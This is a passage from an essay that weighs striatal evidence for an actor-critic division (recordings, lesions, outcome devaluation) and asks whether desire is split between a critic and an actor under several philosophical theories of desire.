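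The rats had therefore learned the task while the dorsal striatum was silent, although they couldn't show it until the drug wore off. Atallah and his co-authors conclude that the dorsal striatum performs the skill but doesn't learn it. They call the ventral striatum a *director*, which learns what the task requires and directs the dorsal striatum to perform the task.

A director, unlike a critic, stores the memory of what to do, so it has to guide the actor on every trial. Silencing it should therefore impair a trained animal, as silencing the ventral striatum did here. In an actor-critic, the actor stores that memory, so a trained animal can choose correctly without the critic. In the researchers' scheme, dopamine cells act as the critic, and the director may pass their influence on to the actor. The researchers suggest that the director reaches the dorsal striatum either through the orbitofrontal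 cortex or by influencing the dopamine cells that supply it.

The researchers tested whether the rats could have chosen correctly just by learning that cocoa means food and approaching the smell. They placed untreated rats directly in scented boxes, with food for one smell and none for the other. These rats learned the association, since they stayed longer in the box with the rewarded smell. But similarly trained rats picked that smell in only 55% of their first five choices in the maze, which was not significantly better than chance, so knowing which smell meant food was not enough to produce the correct choice.

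The experiment is good evidence that rats can learn a choice without a working dorsal striatum, but weaker evidence that the dorsal striatum never learns. The finding that AP-5 didn't affect learning comes from eight rats, and the drug blocks only one form of change in the connections. It did slow the rats' responses, so it was probably reaching the cells. The training was also short. After 60 trials, the rats may still have been choosing with the food in mind, whereas the standard actor-critic is supposed to explain habits. Atallah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which kind of control their task involved.

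Silencing the dorsal striatum after normal training had only a mild effect, which is surprising if the region performs the skill. The researchers suggest that once a rat has made the correct choice many times, the cortex can link the smell to the response without the striatum. The injections were in the middle of the dorsal striatum and probably affected both the dorsomedial and dorsolateral parts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the two parts do different jobs.

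### Cells that follow the worth of an action

If the dorsal striatum predicts how much reward an action will bring, it isn't a pure actor. In *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum*, Samejima, Ueda and colleagues (2005) looked for such predictions in two monkeys that turned a handle left or right for water. Each turn brought either a large or a small amount, and the chance of the large amount depended on the direction. These chances changed after each block of 30 to 150 trials. In one kind of block they were 90% for left and 50% for right, and in another 50% for left and 10% for right.

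In both blocks, turning left is 40 percentage points more likely than turning right to bring the large amount, and the monkeys came to favour it about equally. A pure actor should therefore have much the same preferences in both. A store of action values should hold a different value for turning left in each block, 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other, if the large amount counts as 1 and the small one as 0.

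The researchers analysed 142 cells in the caudate and putamen during the one second that the monkey held the handle still before turning it. The firing of 55 cells (39%) followed the value of turning one way but not the other. In 43 of these, firing was not significantly related to which way the monkey turned or how fast it reacted and moved. Another 16 cells followed the difference between the two values, as an actor's cells might, and 18 were related only to the monkey's behaviour.

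Lau and Glimcher (2008), in *Value Representations in the Primate Striatum during Matching Behavior*, found cells of this kind in monkeys that chose with eye movements. Many of the signals came before the movement, when they could still influence the choice. Other cells tracked the value of the chosen action, mostly just before the movement or for some time after it. Lau and Glimcher suggest the first group helps make the choice and the second helps update the values afterwards.

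A Q-learner needs both signals, one to choose an action and the other to compute its prediction error, whereas a pure actor stores neither value. If these cells do what they appear to do, part of the dorsal striatum both predicts reward and guides choice.

### The statistical objection

In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018), Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argue that the usual methods find action-value cells even where there are none. One reason is that both firing rates and action values change slowly. If a cell's firing drifts upwards over an hour for reasons unrelated to the task, the cell will seem to follow the value of any action whose value rises during that hour. The standard test treats each trial as independent evidence, so it counts the same slow drift hundreds of times.

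They demonstrated the problem by pairing cells with action values from unrelated simulated experiments. The standard analysis should have labelled about 10% of the cells as action-value cells by chance.

| Cells | Wrongly labelled as action-value cells |
|---|---|
| Simulated cells whose firing drifted at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
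| Nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum of rats | 43% |

Recording for longer doesn't help, because the test then accepts weaker relationships as significant while the drift remains.

The other problem is more directly relevant to the actor. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that adjusted its policy using a version of REINFORCE and never computed an action value. They gave the learner cells whose firing followed the probability of choosing one of the actions. The standard analysis labelled 38% of these policy cells as action-value cells.

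The mistake arises because a policy depends on how much better one action is than the other. A policy cell therefore tends to fire more as the left action's value rises and less as the right action's does. Firing is noisy, so often only one of these relationships is statistically significant. The analysis then treats the other as absent and classifies the cell as following a single action's value. Accounting for the animal's choice only reduced the proportion of mislabelled cells to 36%. A pure actor could therefore produce many apparent action-value cells.

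To deal with drift, the researchers proposed comparing each cell's activity with the action values from its own session and from other sessions. A real action-value cell should match its own session better. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from the accumbens and the ventral pallidum, the proportion of cells classified as action-value cells fell from 32% to 3.6%. In simulations, the test detected 29% of real action-value cells, while the standard method detected 42%, but that difference seems too small to explain such a large fall.

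These recordings did not come from the dorsal striatum. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not test the best-known dorsal studies in the same way because the raw data were not public. They had shown that the evidence for dorsal action values was unreliable, but not that the dorsal striatum lacks action values.

### What survived the stricter tests

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings. In the striatal recordings, rats ran through a maze and chose between two places where they might find water. The chance of finding water at each place changed from block to block, for example from 72% on the left and 12% on the right to 21% and 63%. The researchers analysed activity in the last two seconds before the rats could move towards a choice.

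They used four tests designed to deal with drift. One was the comparison between sessions. Another replaced the rat's real session with simulated ones, and the other two scrambled the cell's activity while preserving its slow fluctuations. On simulated cells with no action values, all four tests gave false positives about 5% of the time, as expected by chance. In the real recordings, action-value signals were still more common than expected by chance in the dorsomedial and ventral striatum, but not in the dorsolateral striatum, even with the less demanding methods.

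Shin and colleagues also examined whether the cells might follow a policy. A policy cell should follow the difference between the two action values but not their sum. Across the brain areas they studied, between 26% and 63% of the cells that followed an action value also followed the sum. Others followed the difference, and some followed both. At most 23% in any area followed an action value alone.

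This answers the objection about drift well, at least for rats, but it answers the objection about policy less completely. Because many cells follow the sum, the dorsomedial striatum seems to contain information about reward that a pure actor would not need. But the signals are so mixed that the cells don't look like entries in a Q-learner's table either.

Monkey recordings avoid the problem of drift because the researchers varied the options from trial to trial. The monkeys chose between a small amount of juice and a larger one that often came later, and coloured targets showed the options. Shin and colleagues found a similar mixture of signals in the caudate and the ventral striatum. But Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had already pointed out that when a task shows the animal what each option is worth, a cell may follow the picture's value instead of the action's. *Heterogeneous Coding of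 Temporally Discounted Values in the Dorsal and Ventral Striatum* (Cai, Kim and Lee, 2011) reports that caudate cells in the same juice task followed the difference between the options' values. This finding fits an actor better than it fits a store of separate values.

The absence of action values from the dorsolateral striatum supports the careful version of premise 1, which puts the model-free actor there. But the analysis included 123 cells, so it could have missed a weak signal. Cells in the dorsolateral striatum also carried information about reward at other times, following the value of the chosen action when the rats learned whether they had won water.

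Her, Huh and colleagues (2016), in *Neuronal activity in dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum under the requirement for temporal credit assignment*, report a similar result in rats that had to remember a choice until they discovered its outcome. At that moment, dorsolateral activity combined signals for the choice, action values and reward. An actor needs a record of its choice when the error arrives so that the right preference changes, but it doesn't need the action values. However, the error depends on a prediction, so a region that receives the error will also carry a trace of that prediction. These signals therefore don't prove that the dorsolateral striatum makes predictions of its own.

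### Recording from three regions in one task

Comparisons between regions are easier to interpret when the animals do the same task. Ito and Doya (2015), in *Distinct Neural Representation in the Dorsolateral, Dorsomedial, and Ventral Parts of the Striatum*, recorded from all three regions while rats poked their noses into a left or right hole for food. In the fixed-choice version, a tone told the rat which hole to use. In the free-choice version, a noise gave no such instruction, and the rat had to work out which hole was currently more likely to pay. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a review of how the prefrontal cortex influences the striatum, describes three patterns in this pair of tasks:

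- The ventral striatum was most active at the start of a trial, when its activity reflected the value of the state and which version of the task the rat was doing.
- The dorsomedial striatum represented action values most strongly while the rat was choosing, and more so when the choice was free.
- The dorsolateral striatum represented the action itself, left or right. This signal peaked just before the movement and remained strong when the rat repeated a choice.

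The ventral pattern suits a critic, and the dorsolateral pattern suits a pure actor. The dorsomedial striatum fits neither description, because it seems to represent what each action is worth when the rat needs to compare them. The contrast between free and fixed choices fits this interpretation, since a rat has little reason to compare two holes when a tone has already signaled which one to use.

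These labels still depend on a model of how the rats learned, and the model may be wrong. In a second paper from the same year, *Parallel Representation of Value-Based and Finite State-Based Strategies*, Ito and Doya compared several explanations of rats' free choices. The best one assumed that the rat was in one of a few internal states, each of which determined its choice, and that it moved to another state depending on what it did and whether it got a reward. Repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss is a simple strategy of this kind. The explanation used neither reward predictions nor a model of the world.

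When the researchers simulated choices with each fitted model, only this one reproduced a key feature of the rats' sequences. A rat that chooses by such a rule will appear to follow action values, because a Q-learner also gives high values to actions that have recently been rewarded. Ito and Doya describe the striatum as representing both this strategy and the value-based one in parallel.

### Making the food unpleasant

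*Outcome devaluation* tests whether an animal chooses an action for the sake of its outcome, which recordings can't establish because they show only what a region's activity correlates with. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then make the food less attractive by feeding the rat until it is full or by following the food with a drug that makes the rat ill. Finally, they bring back the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

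Experimenters withhold the food during the test so that the rat can't learn then that pressing brings something unpleasant. All rats gradually stop pressing when no food comes, so experimenters compare rats that no longer want the food with rats that still like it. Pressing is *goal-directed* if the first group presses less, and a *habit* if both groups press equally. After moderate training, rats usually press less for food they no longer want, but after extensive training they often press as much as before.

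A model-free actor-critic shows why habits behave this way. Take a rat that can press a left lever for grain, worth 1, or a right lever for weak sugar water, worth 0.2. After long training, its preference for left exceeds its preference for right by 3. Under the softmax rule, it presses left about 95% of the time, and its critic's estimate for the situation is

V = (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.96.

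The experimenters then feed the rat grain in a different cage and make it ill, so that grain is worth −1. When the rat returns to the levers, its preferences still differ by 3 and its critic still predicts 0.96, because it was not at the levers when it became ill. The rat therefore presses left 95% of the time for a food that disgusts it.

If no food comes, the first press on the left lever produces an error of 0 − 0.96 = −0.96. A rat that still liked grain would have the same error, so the two rats would behave alike throughout the test. If the lever delivers grain, the error is −1 − 0.96 = −1.96. With a learning rate of 0.1, the preference for left falls by about 0.2, which lowers the chance of pressing left only to about 94%. The rat has to get the unpleasant grain from the lever many times before it stops favoring that lever.

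A model-based agent instead stores that the left lever leads to grain and the right lever to sugar water. Once grain is worth −1, pressing left is also worth −1, so the agent chooses the right lever on the next trial.

Devaluation distinguishes an agent that takes the outcome into account from one that doesn't, but it doesn't distinguish an actor-critic from a Q-learner, whose entry for the left lever would also stay at 1 until new experience lowered it. An animal could pass the test without searching a full model of the world. As Daw and colleagues point out in their 2005 chapter, it could store which outcome eventually follows each action and look up how much it currently wants that outcome. It would adapt to spoiled food at once, but not to a new wall in a maze.

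### Damage that separates habits from goals

Damage to the two parts of the dorsal striatum has opposite effects on this test. Daw and colleagues report that damage to the dorsolateral part seems to abolish habits, since rats with this damage press less for food they no longer want, even after extensive training. Yin, Ostlund and colleagues (2005) found that rats with damage to the dorsomedial part keep working for devalued food when healthy rats would cut back, which suggests that this part is the basis of goal-directed action.

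This is the best evidence that the dorsolateral striatum is the actor in a model-free system. It also explains why recordings from the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum differ. A habit needs only a link between a situation and an action, so dorsolateral signals reflect the coming action. Dorsomedial signals reflect the expected outcome of each action, which goal-directed choice depends on.

But goal-directed choice needs more than the dorsomedial striatum. Daw and his co-authors locate this kind of choice mainly in the prefrontal cortex, though they call the evidence for this "rather more flimsy" than the evidence linking the basal ganglia to habits. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even briefly trained rats insensitive to devaluation. So does damage to several areas that help represent outcomes and their worth, including the orbitofrontal cortex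 and the basolateral amygdala. Habits also depend on the cortex, since damage to a neighbouring prefrontal area, the infralimbic cortex, disrupts them.

Both kinds of control can operate in the same animal within seconds of each other. To get food, a rat usually has to press a lever and then push open a flap. After devaluation, some rats keep pressing the lever but stop pushing the flap, as if the first action were a habit and the second were not.

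Daw and colleagues explain this by supposing that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Searching a model is reliable for the flap, which is one step from the food, but errors accumulate when the search begins further back, at the lever. Stored values improve with practice, so after enough training they guide the lever press more reliably than the search does. The same idea explains why rats stay goal-directed longer in tasks with several actions and outcomes, where stored values take more experience to become accurate.

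Unlike the model-based agent in the example, goal-directed animals don't always change their behavior immediately. Some rats press the lever less only after they have tasted the devalued food again, even if no lever was present when they tasted it. On the usual view, the rat has to taste the food to learn that it no longer likes it. Daw and colleagues propose instead that the rat already expects to like the food less but is unsure how much less, and that this uncertainty leaves the habit system in control until the rat tastes the food. If they are right, disabling the habit system should make the rat press less immediately, without tasting the food again. The usual view predicts no such effect.

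### One actor or several

The dorsal striatum contains at least two systems that can select actions, rather than the single actor described in Premise 1. The dorsolateral striatum comes closest to a pure actor, because it represents the coming action, supports habits and shows little sign of action values before a choice. The dorsomedial striatum contributes to choice by representing action values, and part of its role involves expected outcomes, which a standard actor does not use.

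The dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum could still be stages of one process. Her and colleagues found that signals about the rat's choice appeared first in the dorsomedial region and then in the dorsolateral, so the first might make the decision and the second carry it out. But the effects of damage fit this less well. If every choice had to pass through both regions, damage to either should leave the animal unable to choose properly. Instead, each kind of damage leaves the other kind of control working, and the habit system can take over even moderately trained actions when the goal-directed system is disabled.

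Models of the striatum that include both systems therefore tend to treat them as separate learners. In *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior*, each part of the dorsal striatum has its own channels for the available actions, and the two parts compete to control a choice. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* also considers a separate critic for each system, with the shell of the accumbens serving the dorsomedial, model-based system and the core serving the dorsolateral, model-free one. The brain would then contain two actor-critic pairs instead of one.

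Selecting actions isn't confined to the dorsal striatum, either. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (Nejime, Yun and colleagues, 2026) concludes from recordings in monkeys that the ventral striatum and its dopamine supply take an active part in selecting actions as well as valuing options. The value-free system in the tail of the striatum may control well-practised choices too. "The actor" is therefore best used as a name for the dorsolateral habit system, which is one of several systems that can determine what an animal does.

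## Whether a split in learning is a split in desire

The experiments don't support a clean actor-critic division in the brain, where the ventral striatum predicts reward and affects choices only by training the dorsal striatum, and the dorsal striatum selects actions without predicting anything. Even if they did, it would be a division in how people learn from reward. To conclude that human desire divides in the same way, we also need premise 2, that a critic and an actor each do part of what defines desire.

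### Four conditions for a distributed desire

The two regions jointly realize Ann's desire for coffee only if all of the following are true:

1. Each region does part of what defines a desire, rather than only causing the desire or carrying out its effects.
2. Neither region does enough to count as the desire by itself.
3. The contributions of both regions concern the same object, here coffee.
4. The regions are separate systems that work together, rather than parts of a single circuit.

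The fire alarm with a sensor in the attic and a bell in the hall meets all four. Detecting smoke and making a noise are both part of being a fire alarm, and neither device does both. The bell rings because of the same smoke the sensor detects. The devices are also separate, since an electrician could connect the bell to the front door instead, or the sensor to a sprinkler. A ceiling alarm needs the battery inside it, but nobody would describe that alarm as distributed between the battery and the rest of the box.

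The actor-critic algorithm has trouble meeting the requirement of a shared object, because it stores numbers without recording what they are about. Suppose Ann's critic predicts 0.9 units of reward when she enters the kitchen, with 0.6 coming from coffee and 0.3 from biscuits. The critic stores only the total, so it would still predict 0.9 if coffee and biscuits swapped values. The actor stores a preference for walking to the kitchen, and nothing in that preference links it to coffee rather than biscuits.

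The prediction and the preference might both concern coffee because drinking it helped produce the errors that trained them. Or they might concern coffee because of the cortex, which sends signals to both parts of the striatum. If the same cortical cells represent coffee and activate both the prediction and the preference, then both concern coffee in a fairly ordinary sense. The cortical explanation is more convincing, but it makes the cortex a third location of the desire, alongside the two parts of the striatum.

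### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory defines desire by action. In its simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. In a clean actor-critic, that disposition belongs to the actor. The critic helped create the disposition and may later help change it, but it is not part of the current disposition.

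The simplest version seems to count too much as desire, since it implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Michael Smith and others therefore add a role for belief. On their version, Janet desires a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one, such as looking in the fridge, going to the shop or asking a friend. A simple actor can't do this, because it stores a preference for an action without any belief about where the action leads. If Ann hears that the coffee has run out, her actor's preference for walking to the kitchen stays the same. On Smith's version, then, neither half of the actor-critic contains the desire, and we would have to look for it in a model-based system.

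Tics raise the same difficulty as stuttering. In a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), Timothy Schroeder explains the tics of Tourette syndrome as movements that escape the usual control of the basal ganglia. On his account, what we see and think constantly prepares us for many possible movements. The basal ganglia suppress nearly all of them and release a few. People with Tourette syndrome often feel that their urges to tic are not their own, and Schroeder connects this feeling to the absence of that release. If he is right, the dorsal striatum helps make an action feel like one's own, so there is more reason to count the actor as part of desire than to count a mere tendency to move.

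Warren Quinn's example of Radioman suggests that an actor alone still isn't enough for desire. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it, doesn't want to hear anything and can't give a reason. Quinn thought it clear that Radioman doesn't desire to turn on radios, although he is disposed to do it. Anyone who agrees has a reason to say the same of a trained actor without a critic, which is in much the same position.

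Adding a critic might not make Radioman easier to understand. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in the same collection, reply that he would be just as hard to understand if he thought it good to turn on radios, because that opinion would be just as strange. They suggest that he lacks wider dispositions, such as a tendency to make long-term plans, which a critic wouldn't supply. But their reply doesn't address how a critic would affect his habit. If turning on radios brought him nothing, the critic would register a worse outcome than expected and the habit would weaken. With a critic, his tendency to turn on radios would look more like wanting, because it would depend on how things turn out.

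### Desire as what counts as a reward

Schroeder's own theory, set out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), defines desire by its role in learning. To desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of unconscious learning. Wanting coffee usually makes Ann seek coffee and enjoy getting it, but on this view those are effects of her desire and don't define it. Arpaly and Schroeder compare this discovery about desire to the discovery that water is H₂O.

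This reward-based theory seems to fit naturally with the actor-critic account. Schroeder's 2017 chapter divides the work of the basal ganglia in a similar way. The ventral part calculates expected reward, and dopamine signals the difference between actual and expected reward. The motor part, which includes the dorsal striatum, releases actions and stores habits. In his example, you walk into your office and see a new book, which prepares you to say "book" and to reach for it. If a new book is a reward for you, the dopamine signal then helps to release the reaching.

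However, Schroeder doesn't place the desire for the book in either part. He thinks the brain calculates *actual* reward mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, with the hypothalamus contributing for basic needs such as calories and water. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to some perceptions and thoughts but not others, and this selective response makes some things rewards. In the formula for the prediction error, a desire contributes to the reward r, not to the critic's two values. Haas quotes a passage from the 2004 book in which strong desires produce strong reward signals, which strongly affect the motor striatum and, through it, movement. The dorsal striatum therefore comes after the desire in the causal chain.

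The place of the ventral striatum is less clear. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that Schroeder's 2004 book includes the basal ganglia in the reward system, along with the midbrain's dopamine cells. A desire is a representation with the right connection to that system, and that connection might run through the ventral striatum. But the ventral striatum would then matter because it carries the reward signal, not because it predicts reward. Arpaly and Schroeder explicitly deny that predictions are desires, on the grounds that a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't.

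A reward-based desire may still span more than one region, since it needs both a representation in the cortex and a connection to the reward system. But this division differs from the one between critic and actor. Anyone who accepts the theory as Arpaly and Schroeder state it must reject premise 2.

### Desire as expected reward

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identify the wrong states. He proposes that to desire something is for the reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. In a clean actor-critic system, the critic would then realize desires.

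One of Pober's examples is Homer, who loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. Years later he sees one and his mouth waters. He buys it but finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Homer didn't want the bar, because eating it was not rewarding. Its defenders can reply that he wanted a particular taste and falsely believed that the bar would provide it. Pober accepts that this reply is coherent but thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and was disappointed.

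His main argument is that a desire has to move someone before they get what they want, but the brain can register received reward only once they have it. Expected reward rises as soon as a cue appears, so it comes early enough to cause the action.

Pober answers the worry about truth with Bence Nanay's distinction between what a state represents and how the mind uses it. A person can both believe and desire that it will be sunny tomorrow. If tomorrow is cloudy, she should give up the belief, but she has no similar reason to give up the desire. If she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it to make it sunny. On this view, a desire can have the same content as a prediction, as long as the mind uses it differently.

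In a pure actor-critic system, the critic's prediction changes only the agent's future actions, while the actor's preference causes the current one. So if a desire is whatever causes the action at the right moment, the timing argument supports counting the actor's preference as the desire. Pober's conclusion is more plausible for real animals, because a learned cue can attract them directly.

Where we locate desire can affect how much we blame people. Suppose a drug provides 10 units of reward, but long use has raised the predicted reward to 16. Arpaly and Schroeder would count 10 units towards the desire and treat the other 6 as a motivational force that doesn't belong to it. They think people are less to blame for acting on such a force, because it doesn't express what they intrinsically want. If Pober is right, all 16 units belong to the desire, and this argument for reducing blame fails.

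### Objections to the reward-based theory

Critics such as Michael Bratman, Andrew Brook and Noa Latham have objected that the reward-based theory moves too far from the ordinary idea of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a creature that can neither move nor feel. If the creature represents sunny days and those representations drive its learning, then on the theory it desires sunny days, although it wouldn't enjoy one or do anything to bring one about. Schroeder can reply that ordinary ideas only help us find the natural kind that desire belongs to, and science then discovers what that kind is. That reply is reasonable for water but less obviously right for desire, because people may care more about the causes and effects of wanting than about any hidden mechanism.

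Carolyn Morillo accepts the appeal to neuroscience but argues that the reward system's release of dopamine *is* pleasure, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder treats pleasure as a further effect of that release. The evidence favours Schroeder on this point, since rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system.

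Parkinson's disease may be a harder problem for Schroeder. In his 2017 chapter, he uses it against the view that activity in the reward system consists of judgments about what one has reason to do. Severely affected patients have trouble starting to act, yet they give the same account of their reasons as before. If those judgments were states of the reward system, the death of dopamine cells should remove them. But the patients presumably still want things too, even though the cells that carry the learning signal are dying. Schroeder could answer that the connection between representation and reward survives upstream of the damage. He would then have to explain why that connection still counts as a desire when it can no longer drive the learning that defines desire.

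In a more recent objection, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx distinguishes two meanings of "reward", the signal that corrects our expectations and the thing we are trying to achieve (*Evidentialism about Reward*, talk, 2026). If the two were the same, the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered the signal. He proposes that reward signals are only *evidence* of what is worth pursuing, just as light on the retina is evidence of how far away something is. What we want can also change without any new reward, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. If he is right, r is a learner's evidence about what to want, and a theory that identifies desire with the source of r confuses that evidence with the goal.

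### Desire as a representation of value

Chandra Sripada defended *valuationism* in a 2025 paper. De Font-Reaulx describes it as the view that minds contain simple representations of expected value, which steer behaviour. In his slides for a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes value representations as predictions of the reward that will follow from taking a particular action. A Q-learner stores these action values, but a pure actor-critic doesn't. If such representations are desires, a pure actor-critic seems to lack them, even though its critic looks like the place to find them.

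A close relative of the actor-critic does contain action values, but in two places. The advantage learner that O'Doherty and colleagues fitted to the juice experiment stores the value of the state and the advantage of each action. For the better picture, these were 0.5 and +0.1, and together they give the action's value:

0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

Neither store contains 0.6, and both concern the same choice and the same juice. For a valuationist, this is the clearest mathematical example of one desire in two stores. But the state value is the same for every available action, so the agent can choose by comparing the advantages alone and may never add the two numbers. This weakens the example, because it is debatable whether a brain represents a sum that nothing in it uses.

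The same addition doesn't work for a pure actor. If a rat's preference for the left lever exceeds its preference for the right by 3, and its critic predicts 0.96 units of food, adding 3 to 0.96 gives a meaningless number. A valuationist would have to conclude either that the critic's prediction alone is the desire or that neither part contains a desire.

Haas defends a related theory, on which an organism desires something if it unconsciously attributes either reward or expected value to it. This theory covers both wanting coffee and wanting to grind the beans, whereas the reward-based theory covers only things we want for their own sake. But because either attribution is enough, Haas's theory doesn't require a critic and an actor to work together. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas 2023) describes the function of valuation as guiding selection, so on this account the desire guides the actor but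 doesn't include it.

In his talk, Sripada separates an agent's aims from its values and its policy. The reward function captures what the agent seeks for its own sake, and the agent learns values and policies in relation to that function. If those aims are the agent's intrinsic desires, Sripada agrees with Schroeder that intrinsic desires lie on the reward side of the formula.

### Desire as several roles at once

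Other theories, held by some functionalists, define desire by several features together. When Nora wants tea, she tends to make some, feels an urge to get it, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it and judges it a good idea. On these theories, a desire is an internal state that plays *enough* of these roles.

This kind of theory suits the distributed reading much better. Suppose three of Nora's five tendencies are enough for a desire. Her actor makes the tea. Her critic's prediction makes the thought of tea pleasant and keeps drawing her attention to it, which a clean critic could do without affecting the choice. The actor supplies one tendency and the critic two, so they reach three only together. But if the critic also produced the urge, it would have three and would count as the desire without the actor. Philosophers rarely give a full list of tendencies or say how many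 are enough, so the theory allows for a distributed desire but doesn't show that there is one.

Peter Railton's chapter in *The Nature of Desire* provides a more specific reason to include both parts. He thinks a desire involves looking forward to something as well as being motivated to get it. People compare what they looked forward to with what they get, and so learn what to want. Lauria and Deonna suggest that one could read Railton as treating desire as a compound of evaluation and motivation. The critic would then supply the anticipation, the actor would supply the motivation, and the prediction error would supply the comparison. The critic would remain part of the desire even in a fully trained agent, because being ready to learn from disappointment would be part of desiring. Premise 2 is most plausible on a view like this, provided that storing a number can count as looking forward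 to something.

Some theories with several roles don't support a claim about brain regions. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson, regard desires as states we attribute to a whole organism to make sense of what it does. On that view, there is no more reason to locate Nora's desire in two regions than in one.

### A rat without its critic

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for grain, and its critic now predicts almost 1 unit of reward at the lever. An experimenter then silences the rat's ventral striatum with a drug, so that all the critic's predictions become 0. The actor's preferences don't change, and the rat keeps pressing as before.

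As with the damaged critic that Takahashi and colleagues proposed, the error now equals the reward, so the preference for pressing keeps growing as long as grain arrives. If the experimenter stops the grain, an undrugged rat has an error of nearly −1 after the next press and gradually gives up. For the drugged rat, the error is

δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0.

The hypothetical rat's preference never falls, and it keeps pressing a lever that gives no reward until the drug wears off or it collapses. Real rats are less extreme. In the maze experiment by Atallah and colleagues, silencing the ventral striatum after training mildly impaired their choices.

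Does the drugged rat still want the grain while the lever works?

| Theory | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Yes | The rat is still disposed to do what brings grain |
| Disposition to act on beliefs | No, and the drug makes no difference | The actor has no beliefs about what pressing brings |
| Reward-based theory | Yes, if the reward signal survives | Grain still drives learning |
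| Pober's revised theory | Not at the moment | The expectation is inactive |
| Valuationism, if state values count | Not at the moment | No representation of value is active |
| Haas's theory | Yes, but it doesn't want to press | Grain still has reward, but the lever has lost its expected value |
| Several roles | Borderline | The rat acts, but without anticipation or disappointment |

Under the reward-based theory, whether the drugged rat still wants grain depends on the route the reward signal takes. In the striosome model, the signal travels from the hypothalamus to the dopamine cells without passing through the striatum, so grain would still drive learning in the drugged rat. In Schroeder's account, the orbitofrontal cortex sends its signal to the ventral basal ganglia, which compare it with the expected reward. If silencing the region blocks that signal, grain no longer counts as a reward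 and the rat no longer wants it.

"Not at the moment" reflects a distinction between *standing* desires, which people have even when asleep, and *occurrent* desires, which are active now. The drug stops the ventral cells from firing but leaves their connections in place. On Pober's view, the rat therefore keeps its standing desire for grain, although that desire plays no part in the pressing. If the experimenter had destroyed the region, the rat would have lost its standing desire too.

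On the distributed reading, the rat has a damaged realizer, because the part that should register the missing grain has failed while the part that drives pressing still runs. The endless pressing makes this reading attractive, since an animal that wanted grain ought to react in some way when none comes. But a failure to learn doesn't always show a lack of desire. A man with severe amnesia who still wants milk may keep walking to a shop that has closed down. He would stop if someone at the door told him it was closed, whereas the rat's actor stores nothing that such news could change.

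### Other ways to read the same brain

One alternative to distributed desire in the clean actor-critic is that the desire has a single *core realizer*, with causes and effects around it. Someone could accept this and still think that both the critic and the actor matter to desire. The core realizer is the part whose state determines whether someone has the desire. The *total realizer* also includes everything else that must be in place for that part to play its role, and for almost any desire it covers much of the brain. According to Schroeder, losing the motor cortex on both sides causes complete paralysis, but few people would conclude that the desire for coffee is partly in the motor cortex. The claim that desire is distributed is therefore interesting only if it is about the core realizer. The core realizer is the actor on the simplest action-based theory and the critic on Pober's theory,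 so neither theory includes both.

Another possibility is that the brain contains two states that each resemble a desire and can conflict. The rat whose critic values the blue corner while its actor keeps going to the red one might be an example, since we could say it wants to be in both. But a critic that affects choice only through learning doesn't pull the rat towards blue, so the mismatch looks more like a fault in one system than a conflict between two. Conflict is a much better description of a real brain, where predictions attract animals directly. A pigeon that loses food by pecking at a light seems to be subject to two influences, one of which overrides the other.

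One could also treat the critic, the dopamine cells and the actor as parts of one circuit. But each half of a clean actor-critic can do its own job without the other, which makes it harder to argue that the two form one desire. The attic sensor and the hall bell are also separate devices, but the alarm needs both every time there is smoke, whereas a trained actor needs its critic only when something has to change. Someone who thinks that wanting includes being ready to change can accept this looser connection, but someone who thinks a desire is whatever is moving Ann towards the kitchen now can't accept it.

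Finally, there may be no desire at this level. On this view, desire proper is goal-directed, so an animal that keeps working for food that now disgusts it is not acting on a desire for that food. A clean actor-critic split would then explain habits, and wanting would depend on some other system. Schroeder, who bases desire on reward learning, also separates habits from the actions that best display our desires. He cites an experiment in which people guessed from arbitrary pictures whether it would rain or shine and learned after each guess whether they were right. People with amnesia improved almost as fast as healthy people, although they couldn't remember the training. People with Parkinson's disease remembered it normally but guessed almost at random. The amnesic participants had learned a useful response without remembering why it was useful.

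This view seems too strict if it means that habits never express desires. Ann may walk to the kitchen out of habit every morning and still want the coffee. But the view is right that a habit can outlast the desire that produced it.

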